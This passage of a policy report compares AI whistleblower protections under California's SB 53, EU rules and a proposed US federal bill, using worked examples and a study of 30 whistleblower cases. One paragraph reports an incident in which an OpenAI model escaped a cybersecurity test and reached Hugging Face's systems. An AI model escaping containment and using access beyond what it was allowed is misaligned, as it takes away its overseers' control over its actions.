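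The Institute for Law & AI's defence is more useful because it accepts many of the criticisms. It thinks SB 53 greatly improves California's AI safety law but is only a partial success for whistleblowers. "Illusion" fairly describes what contractors received, but it is too harsh for employees, who can now tell the state when a company breaks its safety framework. Not every change to the drafts favoured the companies. An earlier version set the catastrophic threshold at 100 deaths, higher than in the final law.

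It is too early to know whether many people will use the law. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, as it is for company hotlines. The law doesn't specify what the attorney general should do about a danger that breaks no rule. The office may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but SB 53 gives it no clear power to make the company act.

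### The European rules

The EU adopted a general whistleblower directive in 2019. It protects people who learn through their work that someone has broken EU law in certain fields, including product safety, consumer protection and data protection. It applies to contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former staff as well as current employees. Unlike SB 53, it also protects family members, which the Institute for Law & AI considers important in places like the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners often work in AI.

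Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Someone who reported such a breach earlier had protection only if the breach also violated a law in one of the fields the directive already covered. A whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. If her employer then punishes her, the employer has to prove it had a justified reason. She can't sign these rights away in an employment contract.

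European law comes closest to the letter's fourth principle because it protects some public disclosures, as OpenAI's appendix for EU staff acknowledges. Authorities normally have three months to respond, or six in justified cases, which gives employees a clearer test than the letter did of when the official route has failed. Employees can also report directly to an authority without telling the company first.

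The directive still protects reports of legal breaches, not of dangers in general. This limit matters less than the similar one in the United States did in 2024, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Ignoring a serious risk could therefore be a breach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that the Act also lets people complain to a market surveillance authority.

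In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for people who suspect a breach. They can report anonymously in any official EU language, then check on progress and answer follow-up questions through the same encrypted system. Legal protection against retaliation comes separately, from the directive and the national laws that implement it. For the tool's first eight months, someone reporting only a breach of the AI Act had to rely on confidentiality rather than legal protection.

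These rules would offer little protection to most of the letter's signers. An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office useful information about a model sold in Europe, but she would struggle to use European employment protections against an American employer that dismissed her in California.

### The federal bill

On 15 May 2025 Charles Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its contracts the year before, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the Senate. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect reports of security failures that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal AI technology. It would also protect reports of "AI violations", which include breaches of federal law related to AI and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger that AI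 may pose.

The first category would settle a question the letter left open, whether employees could report poor security.

For dangers that break no law, the bill's standard is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues write that courts haven't required employees to predict a catastrophe. SB 53 uses nearly the same wording but also requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk. The federal bill has no minimum number of deaths and no list of ways a model must cause them.

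Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped a cybersecurity test and reached Hugging Face's systems. They imagine an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. Her protection under existing law would have been uncertain. SB 53 covers AI systems that evade control, but she would have needed grounds to expect more than 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage, unless she could show that the company was breaking its published framework. Under Grassley's bill, a reasonable belief in a specific danger to public safety or national security could be enough to protect her.

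Sources disagree about whether the original bill covers independent contractors. Legal 500 lists them alongside current and former employees, while Sayidali and colleagues say a later version extended protection to them. Either way, the federal proposals now include contractors, whom California removed.

A whistleblower who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and seek her job back, double back pay and compensation for other losses. Legal 500 says she would have six years to bring a claim. Sarbanes-Oxley allows 180 days, a deadline that someone who has just lost her job can easily miss while looking for a lawyer.

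The bill would also stop companies from enforcing arbitration clauses that employees signed before a dispute began. These clauses send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, which usually keeps the evidence and result out of public view. SB 53 contains no similar ban. The bill's ban may matter as much to AI employees as the money, because a public case can warn colleagues and outsiders about a company's conduct even if the whistleblower loses.

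Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also included a whistleblower section. In late September Grassley tried to pass his original bill by unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that any senator can block by objecting. The bill was still pending afterwards, according to Legal 500, and neither the amendment nor the broader draft appears to have become law.

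Supporters still use the letter to argue for these proposals. Sayidali and colleagues, for example, begin with Kokotajlo's refusal to sign his exit agreement and quote the signers' complaint about confidentiality agreements. This doesn't show that Grassley's staff relied on the letter when they wrote the bill. Grassley had campaigned on whistleblowing long before 2024.

A federal law might also reduce whistleblower protections in California, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The effect would depend on whether Congress added to state protections or replaced them.

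### Ana and Ben under the newer rules

This progress has been uneven, as the earlier example of Ana and Ben shows. Ana found that a hiring model scored women lower, and Ben found that his company had released a chatbot without the bioweapons test the company had promised in its safety policy.

| Rules | Ana: discrimination in a hiring model | Ben: skipped bioweapons test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, since January 2026 | Almost no change; section 1102.5 already protected her | Protected if he tells the government or a manager that the company broke its published framework |
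| EU rules, since August 2026, for staff in Europe | Protected if the bias breaches data protection law or AI Act rules already in force | Protected if skipping the test breached the AI Act; may go public under certain conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Probably protected, since federal law forbids sex discrimination in hiring | Uncertain, because he must point to a specific danger |

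Ben benefits most from SB 53. In 2024 his company had broken a promise but probably not the law. If it is a large frontier developer and the test was part of its published framework, it has now also broken the law. He doesn't need to know whether the chatbot can help someone make a weapon. If the company is smaller, he would need evidence that it had made a false or misleading statement about its safety work.

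Whether Ben is a covered employee affects how he can report and how strong his remedies are. He would have a right to use the company's anonymous channel if he were a safety tester. If he were a salesman who heard about the missing test over lunch, he could still report the violation under section 1102.5, but the company might not have to let him use the channel.

The federal bill might protect him less. Skipping the test may violate California law, but the bill's first route requires a violation of federal law. He would instead have to argue that the company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The company's promise to run the test would be good evidence that it knew about the danger. But he has no result showing that the model is dangerous, and a court might decide that his claim was too speculative.

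Ana already had a fairly ordinary case, and SB 53 changes little for her because a discriminatory hiring model doesn't create a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. European law could help if she worked in Europe, because the AI Act treats hiring tools as high-risk systems, but she would need to identify a rule that already applied. The federal bill would give her an additional, federal route for her complaint and keep her case out of arbitration.

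Neither of them could safely go to a newspaper under the American rules, and Ben would be risking his job if he did so in San Francisco. If he worked in Paris, he could report to the AI Office, wait for its response, and then possibly speak to a journalist with legal protection.

### Lessons from 30 whistleblowers

Protection from retaliation may not be enough to make people come forward. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 cases from 1978 to 2020 to find out what had encouraged or deterred whistleblowers. They chose the cases at random from published lists of notable whistleblowers and recorded 58 kinds of information about each, such as the person's job, motives and treatment afterwards. The cases came from 15 industries, and none were specific to AI.

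Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation; the higher figure includes cases in which the record was uncertain. Between 20 and 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least 13 per cent received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of roughly half. It helped at least 17 per cent, including Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million from a settlement over pollution in California.

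These figures are not a good estimate of what would happen to an AI employee, because the sample contains only well-known people whose warnings had some effect. It leaves out quiet cases, failed reports and employees who decided to say nothing. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and say their use of famous cases partly explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83 per cent had gone outside. The proportion among all whistleblowers is probably lower, because cases that stayed inside a company were less likely to become famous. Still, the pattern fits the letter's view that employees need a way to report outside the company when the internal process fails.

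Beri and Baker recommend financial rewards, which neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill provides. At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and 27 per cent a financial one. Only four had used a formal process that could have paid them, so the lower figure may not mean that money matters little. Experiments generally find that rewards encourage reporting, though the evidence is mixed on whether payment weakens moral motives.

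The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties that their information brings in. Under SB 53, the same percentages of the maximum $1 million penalty for one violation would give Ben between $100,000 and $300,000, much less than the roughly $1.7 million in equity that Kokotajlo risked. Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage for AI employees unless the penalties are very large. A share of penalties would not help someone who reported a lawful danger, because there would be no penalty.

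Rewards also attract bad tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. Critics of its programme complain that only 30 to 50 employees sort through the tips. An AI office would get fewer tips, but its staff would need to understand technical evidence about models and act quickly if a company was about to release one.

No public body in the United States is clearly the expert recipient that Saunders wanted for these reports. California's SB 53 sends reports of catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, while companies report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Institute for Law & AI thinks both offices will need access to specialist expertise. The EU's AI Office is closer to what Saunders wanted, since it supervises the models it receives reports about.

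Beri and Baker also propose an advice service for people who aren't sure whether they have reasonable cause to report. Mitchell had told the Senate she wanted something similar. SB 53 requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights at least once a year, or to display a notice at work. But an employee couldn't learn from either whether a particular test result is serious enough to report. She would still have to find a lawyer who understood AI.
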